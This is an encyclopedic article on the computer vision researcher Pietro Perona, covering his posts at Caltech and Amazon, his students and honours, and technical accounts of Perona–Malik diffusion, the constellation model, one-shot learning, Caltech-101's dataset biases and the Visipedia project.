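# Pietro Perona: Career in Computer Vision and Work on Algorithmic Bias

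## Who is Pietro Perona, and what posts has he held?

Pietro Perona is an Italian-American engineer who works on computer vision, the field that tries to get machines to extract information from images and video. He has taught at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena since 1991, and in 2017 he also took a post at Amazon. He is known for Perona–Malik diffusion, a way to smooth an image that removes noise but largely preserves edges. He is also known for Caltech-101, a collection of labelled photographs that his group assembled in 2003, and Visipedia, the project behind two apps that identify a bird or a plant from a picture. More recently he has measured algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences, caused by a system itself, in how it performs or responds across groups of people.

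A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness or colour of one point. The grid doesn't mark where a toad ends and the grass begins. Computer vision turns those numbers into a statement such as "there is a toad in the lower left corner", and for a long time nobody could do it well. Perona first attended the field's main conference, the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), as a graduate student in 1988. He recalled in an Amazon Science interview, *Amazon at CVPR*, that about 200 people came and "we had basically no clear idea how to make progress".

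Most current systems learn from examples. Researchers collect images, people label what each one shows, and a program adjusts a statistical model until its answers agree with the labels. These images are the training data. Researchers hold back other labelled images as test data, because a program can do very well on its training images by memorising them. They then compare the program's answers on the test data with the human labels. Perona says in *Pietro Perona's Vision*, a Caltech profile from October 2025, that a program able to categorise will label the images as a person would.

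Either the training set or the test set can mislead researchers. Perona gives the example of a toad. If every training photograph shows it against the same wallpaper, the machine will fail when the toad appears anywhere else, and if the test photographs have the same wallpaper, researchers won't discover the problem. Labels can also cause problems. In the 1990s, Perona worked with Padhraic Smyth and others on finding volcanoes in images of Venus, where nobody could go and check. Their 1994 paper, *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, is listed among his machine-learning publications in ML Anthology's *Perona, Pietro*.

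### Education and posts at Caltech

Perona earned his engineering degree at the University of Padua in 1985 and his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1990. Jitendra Malik supervised his thesis, *Finding Texture and Brightness Boundaries in Images*, which deals with a step that comes before recognition, finding where one region of a picture ends and the next begins. A brightness boundary is a jump from light to dark, like the rim of a white cup on a dark table. Texture boundaries are harder to find, since two regions may be equally bright on average and differ only in their pattern, like gravel next to a lawn. Malik and Perona had already published a computational model of texture segmentation in 1989, and their diffusion method dates from the same years.

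Perona then held two short research posts. He spent part of 1990 at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and then went to the Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), according to *Pietro Perona, Ph.D.*, a profile by the Simons Foundation, a private funder of basic science. He joined Caltech as an assistant professor in fall 1991 and became a full professor in 1996.

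According to Caltech Library's page *Perona, Pietro*, he was a professor at Caltech from 1996 to 2008 and has held his present chair, the Allen E. Puckett professorship, since 2008. The Simons Foundation's profile dates the chair to 2006, but Caltech is the better authority on its own appointments. The earlier date may come from a separate administrative job, as executive officer, which the Caltech page lists as starting in 2006.

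Perona became director of the Center for Neuromorphic Systems Engineering in 1999. The records also differ by a year on when he stepped down, which was 2004 by Caltech's record and 2005 by the foundation's. Neuromorphic engineers design circuits and algorithms that borrow from the nervous system. The National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for the center. The grant's abstract, which Neurotree reproduces in a list of his funding, set the goal of giving machines vision, touch and smell that would match or improve on the human senses. Some online biographies still list him as director, but they are out of date, since the grant ended in 2006.

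The foundation's profile also lists him as leading Caltech's program in Computation and Neural Systems "since 2005". Caltech's record lists only the executive officer post, from 2006 to 2010, without naming a program. These are probably the same job, in which case he left it in 2010. His most recent administrative title, in the October 2025 profile, is director of Caltech's Information Science and Technology initiative.

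### Computation and Neural Systems, and measuring behaviour

Some versions of Perona's title include Computation and Neural Systems (CNS), a doctoral program that Caltech founded in 1986 to study how nervous systems compute and how engineers can use that knowledge. When the NSF first funded the neuromorphic center, CNS had 34 doctoral students in the laboratories of 20 professors from engineering, biology, chemistry, mathematics and the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Perona's interests fit the program. On his CNS faculty page, Caltech's *Pietro Perona* (2014), he writes that he studies how "the brain or a machine" may learn to sort images into categories from almost no initial knowledge. The methods he lists range from machine learning to visual psychophysics, which measures how people respond to carefully controlled images. From 2007 to 2012, he and Nathan Lewis also held an NSF grant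 for an electronic nose.

Perona builds computer vision systems that score animal behaviour in video, in collaboration with the Caltech biologists David Anderson, Markus Meister and Michael Dickinson. To learn what a gene or a group of neurons does, scientists often alter it in a fly or a mouse and watch what changes. Scoring the behaviour by hand is slow because someone has to watch hours of video and note every chase and lunge, and two observers may disagree on what counts as a lunge. According to his Caltech research page, *Pietro Perona*, the aim is to let geneticists and neuroethologists (biologists who study the neural basis of natural behaviour) trace the links between genes, brains and behaviour.

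A program that detects the actions of fruit flies on film has to find each fly in every frame, keep track of which is which when they touch, and turn their positions and movements into numbers, such as the distance between them or the angle at which one faces the other. A second stage decides which action the numbers fit. It learns to do so from stretches of film that an expert has already labelled, so the training and test data are pieces of behaviour instead of photographs of objects. The result is a record of when each action occurred, which biologists can use to compare altered flies with ordinary ones. *Detecting Social Actions of Fruit Flies*, which Perona wrote with Eyrun Eyjolfsdottir, Anderson and others in 2014, belongs to this line of work. Amazon Science's staff profile, *Pietro Perona*, describes the work more playfully, mentioning papers on "how to make flies angry, or fall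 in love".

Because expert labels are expensive, the group has devoted much of its later work to reducing the number needed. In a 2022 paper, Jennifer Sun, Perona and colleagues described a program that finds useful points on an animal's body in behavioural videos without a person marking them first. The group also shares data. Caltech Library's list of his papers includes a 2021 dataset of pairs of mice interacting. In 2023, Perona and a large team of engineers and biologists published a benchmark covering several species, with shared data and tasks for comparing methods.

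### Amazon

Perona joined Amazon in September 2017. He was on leave from Caltech when the staff profile appeared about three months later. His task was to create computer vision services for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing arm, so that customers could analyse images and video streams automatically.

When Caltech announced a collaboration with AWS that put part of the AWS computer vision team in Pasadena, it named Perona as one of the architects. More than a dozen AWS staff, including Perona, worked on the campus at first. AWS committed $2.5 million to Caltech for graduate fellowships and cloud computing credits. Perona argued that Caltech stays small on purpose and can hire only a few professors in any one area, while most of its best doctoral students leave town when they finish. He said an industrial laboratory nearby would keep some of those students in the area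 and give the faculty more colleagues.

Amazon's profile gives Perona's title as "Amazon Fellow" and then directs readers to the Amazon Scholars program. Amazon uses "Scholar" for academics who work for it while keeping their university posts. Amazon Science's *Preskill wins prize for work on learning and quantum computing*, for example, describes the physicist John Preskill as both an Amazon Scholar and a Caltech professor. "Fellow" is a common title in the technology industry for high-ranking technical staff, as opposed to managers, but neither of Amazon Science's pieces on Perona defines it. Most likely, "Scholar" describes his working arrangement and "Fellow" his standing within it.

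Perona held the Amazon post for at least some years, but it is unclear whether he still does in late 2026. The CVPR interview lists his Amazon and Caltech titles together, with no mention of leave. It dates from about 2021 or later, since in it he mentions a paper, written with a student, on how a machine can learn the idea of number by playing with small objects, and Caltech Library dates that paper to 2021. More recent evidence is thin. Caltech's October 2025 profile doesn't mention Amazon, but it was about bird and plant apps, so the omission may not be significant.

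### Students

Fei-Fei Li, who finished her doctorate at Caltech in 2005, has had the widest influence of the people who trained with Perona. She built labelled image collections in his laboratory and later created ImageNet, which now has more than 20,000 categories and millions of images. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the competition Li had set up around ImageNet. Much of the field switched to deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, because of that result. Li is now a professor at Stanford.

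Rob Fergus studied under Perona at Caltech but took his doctorate at Oxford with Andrew Zisserman, though he is often listed as Perona's doctoral student. The three wrote several papers together. Fergus later devised, with Matthew Zeiler, a way to show what the inner layers of a neural network respond to. Silvio Savarese worked with Perona on the hard problem of recovering the shape of a mirror-like surface when the image shows only a distorted reflection of something else. He later taught at Stanford.

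Stefano Soatto went into industry. He first heard of Perona's thesis at what he calls "a random seminar", travelled to MIT to meet him, and a year later joined his first cohort of students at Caltech, where he finished his doctorate in 1996. He is now on leave from the University of California, Los Angeles, and is a vice president at AWS, the company Perona also joined. Soatto told ENGenuity, in its *Alumnus Profile*, that he led the teams behind many of AWS's AI services. Serge Belongie published with Perona in 1994, a year before finishing his bachelor's degree at Caltech, and the two later founded Visipedia.

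### Honours

Neurotree lists an NSF Young Investigator grant to Perona, running from 1994 to 2000, for research on tracking people's faces, hands and limbs so that they could communicate with computers by sight. This is almost certainly the award that the Simons Foundation's profile lists, with the wrong name and year, as a "1996 NSF Presidential Young Investigator Award". The NSF closed the Presidential Young Investigator program in 1991 and replaced it with the NSF Young Investigator awards.

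Perona won the best paper award at CVPR in 2003. He had only one paper at the conference that year, so the award must have been for *Object Class Recognition by Unsupervised Scale-Invariant Learning*, written with Fergus and Zisserman. They showed how a program could learn what a class of objects looks like from photographs in which nobody had outlined the object, whatever size it appeared. In 2013 the paper also won the Longuet-Higgins Prize, which is given to CVPR papers that have had a significant impact ten years on. It is the only entry for that year in the IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's list of winners, *Longuet-Higgins Prize*.

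Perona has twice shared the Koenderink Prize, the counterpart award at the European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), according to the award lists of ECVA, the association behind the conference. In 2010 it went to *Unsupervised Learning of Models for Recognition*, a forerunner of the 2003 paper that he wrote in 2000 with Markus Weber and Max Welling. In 2024 it went to *Microsoft COCO* (2014) by Lin, Maire and colleagues, and Perona was one of the eight authors. The paper introduced COCO, short for "Common Objects in Context", a dataset of 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. It has 2.5 million labelled objects, each with its own outline, in 91 categories that a four-year-old would recognise.

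The IEEE PAMI Technical Committee's *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community* lists the 13-member COCO team, including Perona, as a 2023 winner of the Mark Everingham Prize, which rewards selfless contributions such as shared data or software. His main career award came in 2021, when the organisers of the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) named him and Cordelia Schmid Distinguished Researchers.

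His two latest honours are for work with Belongie. In September 2025 the American Computer & Robotics Museum in Montana gave them a Stibitz-Wilson Award for Visipedia. According to the museum's *2025 Stibitz-Wilson Honorees* (2025), people have downloaded Visipedia's apps more than 30 million times. On 10 September 2026, at ECCV in Malmö, a team they lead won the Everingham Prize for a long series of workshops, datasets and contests on distinguishing very similar categories, such as bird species. In its announcement, the Pioneer Centre for AI (2026), a Danish research centre that Belongie directs, credits that series with building the momentum behind the apps.

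## How does Perona–Malik diffusion work, and why did it matter?

Perona and Malik presented their diffusion method at a workshop in Miami in 1987, while Perona was Malik's doctoral student, and published the full account in 1990. The method deals with noise, the random speckle that a camera or scanner adds to a picture. A program that detects edges by searching for sudden changes in brightness will find many false ones in a noisy image, so engineers usually smoothed the image first.

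The standard tool was Gaussian smoothing, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The weights follow a bell curve, so nearer pixels count more. Averaging reduces noise because random errors partly cancel. Near an edge, though, the average includes pixels from both sides, so a sharp change in brightness becomes gradual.

Gaussian smoothing is mathematically the same as the spread of heat. Letting brightness flow like heat from bright areas to dark ones for a time t gives the same image as smoothing with a Gaussian of standard deviation √(2t). Because the rate of diffusion is the same everywhere, brightness spreads across the outline of a face as readily as within a cheek.

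Perona and Malik (1990), in *Scale-space and edge detection using anisotropic diffusion*, tried to improve on Andrew Witkin's idea of scale-space. Witkin described an image by a series of copies, each smoother than the last, so that a program could work with fine detail or broad shapes. In the smoother copies, edges drift from their true positions, and the junctions where edges meet disappear. In Perona and Malik's example of a treetop against the sky, the leaves should first merge into a single green blob, but Gaussian smoothing mixes the green with the blue long before that happens. They wanted a method that smoothed within regions before smoothing between them, kept boundaries sharp and in place at every level, and created no detail that the original lacked.

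### The equation

If someone already knew where the edges were, the solution would be easy: let heat flow freely inside each region and block it at the borders. But finding the edges is the whole problem. Perona and Malik therefore used a rough guess that the computer could update as it went along, namely how steeply the brightness changes at each point. Their equation is

∂I/∂t = div( g(|∇I|) ∇I )

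Here I is the brightness at a point in the image, and t is an artificial time that measures how much smoothing has taken place. The left-hand side is the rate at which brightness changes at that point. The gradient, ∇I, is an arrow pointing in the direction in which brightness rises fastest, and its length, |∇I|, is the steepness of the rise. The function g is the conduction coefficient, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how easily brightness flows. The divergence, div, adds up the flow around a point. Brightness flows from light to dark, against the arrow, so a positive divergence means more arrives than leaves. If g equals 1 everywhere, the equation is the ordinary heat equation and gives Gaussian smoothing.

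The edge-preserving behaviour comes from making g small where the gradient is large. Perona and Malik proposed two functions, with s standing for the size of the gradient:

g(s) = exp(−(s/K)²)

g(s) = 1 / (1 + (s/K)²)

K is a threshold in units of brightness change. Where the change is well below K, g is close to 1 and smoothing goes ahead almost as usual, but as the change rises well above K, g approaches 0 and smoothing nearly stops. Perona and Malik found that the exponential function favours high-contrast edges over faint ones, while the fraction favours wide regions over small ones. They either set K by hand or recomputed it at every step so that 90% of the image's gradients fell below it.

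### On a grid of pixels

A digital image has no continuous gradient, only differences between neighbouring pixels. Each round of the computer version goes as follows:

1. For every pixel, subtract its brightness from that of its neighbours to the north, south, east and west.
2. Put the size of each difference into g, which gives a separate conduction coefficient for each of the four directions.
3. Multiply each difference by its coefficient, add up the four products, and multiply the sum by a step size λ between 0 and 1/4.
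4. Add the result to the pixel's old brightness. Once every pixel has its new value, start again from the new image.

The coefficient is zero at the border of the image, so no brightness leaks out. Because λ is at most 1/4, each new value is a weighted average of the pixel's old value and those of its four neighbours. The new value can't be brighter than the brightest of the five or darker than the darkest, so the procedure cannot create new bright or dark spots.

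Two neighbouring pixels with no others around them can serve as an example, using the fractional g with K = 10 and λ = 0.25. If they differ by 2 because of noise, g = 1/(1 + 0.04), or about 0.96, and each pixel moves 0.25 × 0.96 × 2 ≈ 0.48 towards the other. The gap shrinks to about 1.04. If they differ by 50 because an edge runs between them, g = 1/(1 + 25), or about 0.04. Each pixel again moves by about 0.48, so the gap shrinks only to about 49.04. Plain diffusion would have halved both gaps, to 1 and 25. After ten rounds of Perona–Malik diffusion, the noise gap is about 0.002 and the edge gap is still about 39.5. Ten rounds of plain diffusion would have reduced the edge gap to about 0.05.

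### Why edges can get sharper

Two isolated pixels can only move closer together, but in a longer row the difference across an edge can grow. Suppose four pixels have brightness 100, 105, 135 and 140, which is a slightly blurred edge, and K and λ are as before. The flow between two neighbours is proportional to their difference multiplied by g. This product is 4 for the outer differences of 5, but only 3 for the central difference of 30. The second pixel therefore loses more to its darker neighbour than it gains across the edge, and the third gains more from its brighter neighbour than it loses. After one round the values are 101, 104.75, 135.25 and 139. The row's range has shrunk from 40 to 38, but the central step has grown from 30 to 30.5, whereas plain diffusion would have cut it to 17.5.

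In general, the flow s·g(s) rises with the gradient s to a peak and then falls. The peak is at s = K for the fractional g and at about 0.71K for the exponential. Below the peak, the equation behaves like ordinary heat flow. Above it, the equation behaves across the edge like heat flow run backwards in time, which turns ramps into steps.

A problem is well-posed if it has exactly one solution and that solution changes only slightly when the starting data change slightly. Backward heat flow, which tries to undo blurring, is ill-posed. Many different sharp images blur into almost the same smooth one, so a tiny change in the smooth image can produce a huge change in the sharp image recovered from it.

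Perona and Malik knew of the danger but thought worry about it "unwarranted" in their case, because they could prove that brightness never leaves its original range. That rules out ripples that grow without limit, but it doesn't show that the equation has a solution, or that it has only one. Wielgus (2014), in *Perona-Malik equation and its numerical properties*, surveys later results, which were discouraging. In 1998 Bernd Kawohl and Nikolai Kutev showed that in one dimension, a starting signal with a stretch steeper than the threshold generally has no solution that lasts for all time and keeps a continuous slope. If the slope is allowed to jump, the one-dimensional equation has infinitely many solutions, according to a proof cited in *A class of forward-backward regularizations of the Perona-Malik equation with variable exponent* (2025). The situation is slightly better in two dimensions,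 where some images with steep regions do have smooth solutions that last for all time.

### The 1992 repair

Two years after the 1990 paper, Catté, Lions and colleagues (1992), in *Image selective smoothing and edge detection by nonlinear diffusion*, published a version with a proof that a solution exists and is unique. They changed only the input to g. Instead of the gradient of the image itself, they used the gradient of a copy that had gone through a little Gaussian smoothing:

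∂I/∂t = div( g(|∇(G_σ ∗ I)|) ∇I )

G_σ is a bell curve of width σ, and the star stands for the averaging. The method uses the smoothed copy only to locate edges, and the diffusion still acts on the unsmoothed image.

The change also dealt with a practical fault. The original method preserves a noisy pixel if it differs from its neighbours by more than a real edge does. Perona and Malik had acknowledged this and suggested estimating noise and contrast locally as a remedy. Alvarez, Lions and Morel (1992), in *Image Selective Smoothing and Edge Detection by Nonlinear Diffusion. II*, explain that the smoothed gradient largely ignores such isolated spikes, so the diffusion can remove them. However, the user has to choose σ as well as K, and the old instability generally returns as σ shrinks towards zero. Wielgus also notes the irony of using Gaussian smoothing to repair a method meant to replace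 it.

### The Perona–Malik paradox

On a computer, the unrepaired method produces stable, useful pictures, even though its equation ought to be hopelessly unstable. Kichenassamy (1997) gave this puzzle its name in *The Perona-Malik paradox*.

A fixed pixel grid limits the sharpening, because an edge can't become steeper than a full jump between two adjacent pixels. Joachim Weickert, a mathematician who built much of the theory of these filters, and his co-author Benhamouda proved that a standard version on a pixel grid is well-posed. In *Anisotropic Diffusion in Image Processing*, Weickert (1998) describes how its solution stays within the original range of brightness and eventually settles to a uniform grey.

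One instability, known as staircasing, remains visible. A smooth ramp, such as the shading on a curved wall, can break up into flat terraces with sudden jumps between them. Finer grids produce more stairs, so a higher resolution doesn't bring the result closer to a single correct answer. In *An Analysis of the Perona-Malik Scheme*, Esedoḡlu (2001) studied the terraces in one dimension and observed that they merge but never split, and that the jumps between them don't move. Staircasing occurs only in wide, steep regions, which are uncommon in real pictures unless the pictures are very blurred. This largely explains why the early results looked so good. Esedoḡlu also showed that if the threshold rises in the right way as the grid gets finer, the one-dimensional method approaches a definite limit, in which each smooth piece follows ordinary heat flow and conditions at the jumps link the pieces.

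That is still not a full theory of the original equation. Kichenassamy (2007) proposed another explanation, based on a space of functions whose jumps stay in fixed places, but *Monotonicity properties of limits of solutions to the semi-discrete scheme* (2023) says a satisfactory account of the paradox is "still out of reach".

### Is it really anisotropic?

Perona and Malik called their method anisotropic diffusion, and the name is still used. "Anisotropic" means "dependent on direction", but Weickert objects that the equation does not fit that description. At any given point, g is a single number that slows the flow without changing its direction, so brightness always flows straight down the gradient. Weickert calls this diffusion isotropic but varying from place to place. A truly anisotropic filter needs a diffusion tensor, a small matrix that can set different rates across and along an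 edge.

The distinction matters near an edge, where Perona–Malik diffusion slows down in every direction and leaves the noise in place. Weickert's filter slows diffusion across the edge but lets it continue freely along the edge, which removes noise there too. However, the objection applies more to the equation than to the program Perona and Malik ran. They computed separate coefficients for horizontal and vertical differences, and noted that this corresponds to a slightly different equation with a simple tensor. Their program was therefore anisotropic, but its preferred directions were those of the pixel grid rather than those of the edges in the image.

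### What people used it for

Perona and Malik mainly used diffusion for edge detection. They compared their results by eye with those of John Canny's detector, then a leading method, on a small number of images. Their edges stayed in place as the smoothing increased, and the junctions survived. Canny's method also needed extra stages to thin and link the detected edges, and diffusion made these almost unnecessary. Diffusion was slower on an ordinary computer, but it suited parallel hardware because each pixel's update depends only on its nearest neighbours. Alvarez and colleagues, mathematicians who set out the method's faults, still praised it, writing that many researchers had spent two decades looking for edges this stable.

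The method's larger influence was on how people designed filters. Engineers had adapted smoothing to image content since the 1960s, but Weickert credits Perona and Malik with the first formulation as a partial differential equation, which let researchers apply a large body of mathematics to the subject. By 1998, researchers had used nonlinear diffusion filters of this family for fingerprints, satellite data, infrared target tracking and especially medical images. A commercial package for viewing medical scans also included them.

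Neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean pictures have since replaced hand-designed filters as the leading way to denoise ordinary photographs. Some researchers combine the two approaches, as in *Reinforced Diffusion* (2025), which applies learning to anisotropic diffusion. Perona–Malik filtering needs no training images and is still used as a preparatory step. *Multi-stage PDE-based image processing techniques for noisy MRI scans* (2025) uses it to clean up scans before a program divides them into regions. The paper also describes a variant with an extra term that keeps the image close to the original scan, so the user no longer has to decide when to stop the filter before everything turns grey. Weickert had remarked that an earlier filter with such a term only shifts the difficulty, because someone must now decide how strong to make the term.

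The equation has also become a test problem for other techniques. *Physics-Aware Linearized ADMM and Its Unrolling* (2026) treats Perona–Malik diffusion as a known kind of blur and tests a method for recovering the original picture from the smoothed one. Generative diffusion models, which create new images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise, are a different technique despite the shared name.

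## How did he help machines learn to recognise objects and species?

From the mid-1990s, much of Perona's work dealt with visual categorization, which means recognising that an image shows a member of a class, such as a frog or a car. Diffusion could clean up an image and help locate its edges, but it couldn't solve this harder problem. A particular car keeps the same shape from one photograph to the next, but a program that recognises cars in general has to accept both sedans and pick-up trucks and learn from examples what they have in common.

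Most methods at the time needed a lot of human help with those examples. People had to photograph objects against plain backgrounds or click on the same points in every picture, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Clicking on points is tedious for faces, and an octopus has no obvious points to click on. Perona and his students spent a decade trying to reduce first the human help a program needed, and then the number of pictures it needed.

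### The constellation model

Their main tool was the constellation model, which Perona had developed with Michael Burl and Thomas Leung. It describes an object as a few distinctive parts, each a small patch of the image, in a flexible arrangement. In a face, for example, the corners of the eyes look similar from person to person, and the distances between them vary only within limits. In early versions, a person had to mark the parts by hand. Weber, Welling and Perona automated that step in *Unsupervised Learning of Models for Recognition* (2000).

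They took 200 photographs containing a face, 200 containing the rear of a car, and matching sets of the same surroundings without the object. Half of each set was for training. The program then built its model in three steps:

1. It found points that stand out, such as corners and small circles, about 150 in each picture.
2. It cut out a patch of 11 by 11 pixels around each point and grouped similar patches together. Patches from a face recur in picture after picture, while most background patches don't, so the larger groups tend to be parts of the object. About 80 candidate parts remained for each category.
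3. It picked a few candidates at random, fitted a model of their arrangement, and measured how well the model separated pictures with the object from pictures without it. It then swapped one part for another candidate, kept the swap if the score rose, and stopped when no swap helped.

The program starts with neither the typical layout of a face nor the positions of parts such as the eye corner in each picture, though either would make the other easy to compute. It guesses a layout, computes how probable each way of matching patches to parts would be under that guess, and recomputes the layout with the matches weighted by those probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the layout is stable, a procedure called expectation-maximization.

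To classify a new picture, the program computes a ratio:

R = Σₕ p(X, h | object) / p(X, h₀ | no object)

X stands for the patches found in the picture and their positions. Each h is one way of matching patches to parts, and h₀ assigns every patch to the background. If R exceeds a threshold, the program reports the object as present. Because the sum includes matches with missing parts, the program can still detect a partly hidden face.

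On new pictures, the best four-part models were right 93.5% of the time for faces and 86.5% for cars, where guessing would give 50%. No person appeared in both the training and the test pictures. The program often selected parts that a person would not have chosen, such as points along the hairline, and it almost never used noses. For cars, it first selected the dark shadow underneath, until the researchers filtered the pictures to reduce differences in colour and lighting. The shadow was a good clue in those photographs, but it isn't part of a car. Perona met the same difficulty on a larger scale years later.

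The "unsupervised" learning in the title still required someone to sort the pictures into those with a face and those without, though nobody marked where the face was. Perona's later papers call this weak supervision.

The model also required objects to appear at roughly the same size. Fergus, Perona and Zisserman removed that limit in their prize-winning paper of 2003. Their program recorded the scale of each patch as well as its position, and measured the distances between parts relative to that scale. It also learned the appearance and arrangement of the parts together, whereas Weber and colleagues had fixed the candidate patches first. In tests on six categories, the same program was right about 96% of the time for faces and 90% for airplanes. But it needed hundreds of training pictures for each category.

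### Learning from one to five pictures

A child can learn what a giraffe is without seeing hundreds of pictures. Perona, Fei-Fei Li and Fergus suspected that learning some categories makes later ones easier to learn, because someone who has learned a few kinds of object already has some idea of what objects are like. They first tested this in *A Bayesian approach to unsupervised one-shot learning of object categories* (2003), using one to five training pictures. The fullest account is their *One-Shot Learning of Object Categories* (2006).

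A four-part constellation model has 107 adjustable numbers, or parameters: 27 for the arrangement of the parts and 80 for their appearance. A common rule of thumb calls for five to ten examples per parameter, which would mean at least 500 pictures. Li and her co-authors made up for the missing pictures with a prior, a probability distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before any picture of the new category arrives. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the pictures:

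p(θ | training pictures) ∝ p(training pictures | θ) × p(θ)

Here θ is the full set of parameters, p(θ) is the prior, and the left side is the posterior. For motorbikes, they trained ten ordinary models each for faces, spotted cats and airplanes, and used the average and spread of those 30 models to set the prior.

Models of cats and faces can help a system learn to recognise motorbikes because the prior drawn from them contains general information about objects, such as how consistent their parts tend to be. The researchers also trained models on random background scenes, and the parameters of those models fell in a different region from those of real objects. The prior therefore steers learning away from arrangements that look like clutter.

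There was a second ingredient. Ordinary fitting, known as maximum likelihood, picks the single set of parameters that best explains the training pictures, and with only two or three pictures that choice may be badly wrong. The Bayesian program kept every plausible set and averaged their predictions, weighted by the posterior:

p(new picture | training pictures) = ∫ p(new picture | θ) p(θ | training pictures) dθ

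Li and colleagues also tested whether the averaging mattered by comparing it with a method that used the same prior but chose a single best set of parameters. The averaging method consistently did better when there were few examples.

With the prior but no pictures of faces, the program performed at chance. One picture of a face raised its accuracy to 82%. Other categories were harder. After one picture, the error rate was still 35% for crocodiles and 42% for mayflies. In some of the pictures it got wrong, the program had found few points on the animal itself. Its advantage over ordinary fitting also faded quickly, and with 15 pictures the two did about equally well on average, probably because a prior from three categories is crude. When the researchers taught the program an artificial triangle using a prior that already favoured triangles, ordinary fitting needed more than 100 examples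 to catch up. They rightly called their implementation "just a toy", but the idea of reusing knowledge from earlier categories has lasted.

### Caltech-101

Testing a general method on four or six categories wasn't very convincing, so Li, Fergus and Perona assembled a larger collection, described in *Learning Generative Visual Models from Few Training Examples* (2004). They chose category names by flipping through a dictionary and picking entries that came with a drawing. They downloaded pictures for each name from Google's image search, and two graduate students removed the irrelevant ones, such as a zebra-patterned shirt under "zebra". Four older categories brought the total to 101, and the group also collected a set of background pictures by searching for "things".

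The paper doesn't name the two students and describes them as unconnected with the experiment. Caltech's data record, *Caltech 101* (Li, Andreetto and Ranzato, 2022), credits those three with collecting the pictures in September 2003. Marco Andreetto and Marc'Aurelio Ranzato most likely did the sorting. The collection holds about 9,100 pictures, each roughly 300 by 200 pixels, with a hand-drawn outline of every object. Most categories have about 50 pictures, but the smallest has 31 and the largest about 800.

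In the original test, the program learned one category at a time from 1, 3, 6 or 15 randomly chosen pictures. It then had to separate up to 50 new pictures of that category from 50 background pictures. The researchers repeated each trial ten times with different training pictures. With a single training picture, the average score in the 2004 paper was 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Other researchers adopted a much harder test, in which a program had to name a picture's category out of all 101. Guessing would be right about 1% of the time. The one-shot program managed 10.4% with three training pictures per category, 13.9% with six and 17.7% with 15. Within two years the best results had reached about 60%, according to Ponce, Berg and colleagues in *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (2006). By 2013 Zeiler and Fergus had reached 86.5% with a neural network first trained on the much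 larger ImageNet collection. A Microsoft team passed 93% the following year, which left little room to measure further improvement.

### What was wrong with the pictures

Ponce and colleagues credited Caltech-101 with helping to revive research on categories, but they doubted that the rising scores meant better recognition. Most of the objects were in the centre of the picture, at a similar size and in a stereotyped pose, with little clutter around them. Antonio Torralba, one of Ponce's co-authors, demonstrated this by averaging all the pictures in each category. Many of the averages were easy to recognise, but they would have been a grey blur if the objects had varied in position and pose.

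A simple program could exploit this regularity. It shrank each picture to a standard size, compared it point by point with the training pictures, and copied the label of the closest match. It scored 16%, while the one-shot program scored about 17%. The comparison is unfair to the one-shot program, which was designed to find objects anywhere in a picture and got no credit for doing so. But it shows that the test couldn't distinguish a flexible method from a rigid one. The three leading methods of 2006 also scored nearly the same despite using quite different models, so the scores were little help in deciding which approach to pursue.

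Some of the uniformity came from the constellation model. To keep the number of possible matches manageable, the program required the parts to be in order from left to right. With four parts and 20 patches, this cuts the number of complete matches from 116,280 to 4,845. But the parts of a tall, narrow object have no stable left-to-right order, so the group rotated pictures of such objects. They also flipped motorbikes and airplanes to face the same way. Both changes made sense for their experiment but became flaws once hundreds of other researchers used the pictures as a general test.

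Backgrounds were a wider problem. Ponce and colleagues reported an experiment by Jianguo Zhang and others in which a program was given only features from outside the object, using pictures from PASCAL, a rival European collection. On the easier of two test sets, the background alone was often enough to identify the category, since cars tend to appear near streets and parking lots. Programs trained on pictures with varied backgrounds were more robust than those trained on plain or constant backgrounds, which failed more often on ordinary scenes.

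In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (2011), Torralba and Efros extended the criticism to the whole field. They argued that collections meant to represent the visual world, including Caltech-101, had become closed worlds. Dataset bias means correlations or gaps in a set of images that can distort what a system learns or its test results. They trained a program to tell which of 12 well-known collections a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing, so each collection had a recognisable style.

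Perona's group had already recognised part of the problem with Caltech-101. *Caltech256 Image Dataset* (Griffin, Holub and Perona, 2006), the page for its successor, lists the older set's drawbacks, including "Soon will saturate performance". According to Caltech's record, the new set has 30,607 pictures in 256 categories, with at least 80 in each, and lacks the artificial rotation of the old one. Accuracy was about half what it had been on Caltech-101. But Caltech-256 still consisted of pictures of single objects from web searches. ImageNet addressed the complaint about size with more than 14 million pictures, and COCO addressed the complaint about staging with everyday scenes in which objects overlap and appear off-centre.

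ImageNet and COCO both depended on paid crowd workers. Perona told Amazon Science that Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, was "one of the three big factors" behind the AI revolution, along with faster processors and the supply of pictures on the internet. He was an Amazon employee speaking to an Amazon publication, but his point holds for both datasets, since no laboratory could have labelled millions of pictures by itself.

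### Visipedia

Perona leads Visipedia with Serge Belongie. The project started from the problem that crowd workers can label a picture "bird", but few can tell a Caspian tern from an elegant tern. The Perona Lab describes the project's aim as a visual interface to Wikipedia, in which pictures are "first-class citizens alongside text". Someone who saw an unfamiliar bird could submit a photograph and get an article about it.

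Under the plan, experts supplied names and the features that separate similar species. Crowd workers, who didn't need to know any species, marked a bird's beak or reported its wing colour. Algorithms combined the answers, learned from them, and took over more of the labelling as they improved. Because workers differ in skill and care, Welinder, Perona and colleagues also built a statistical model in 2010 that estimated each worker's competence and bias along with the correct labels.

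The project needed pictures of categories that are hard to tell apart. *Caltech-UCSD Birds 200* (Welinder, Branson and colleagues, 2010) supplied about 6,000 photographs of 200 bird species. A 2011 version nearly doubled the number of photographs and marked 15 body parts. It became a standard test for recognising similar categories.

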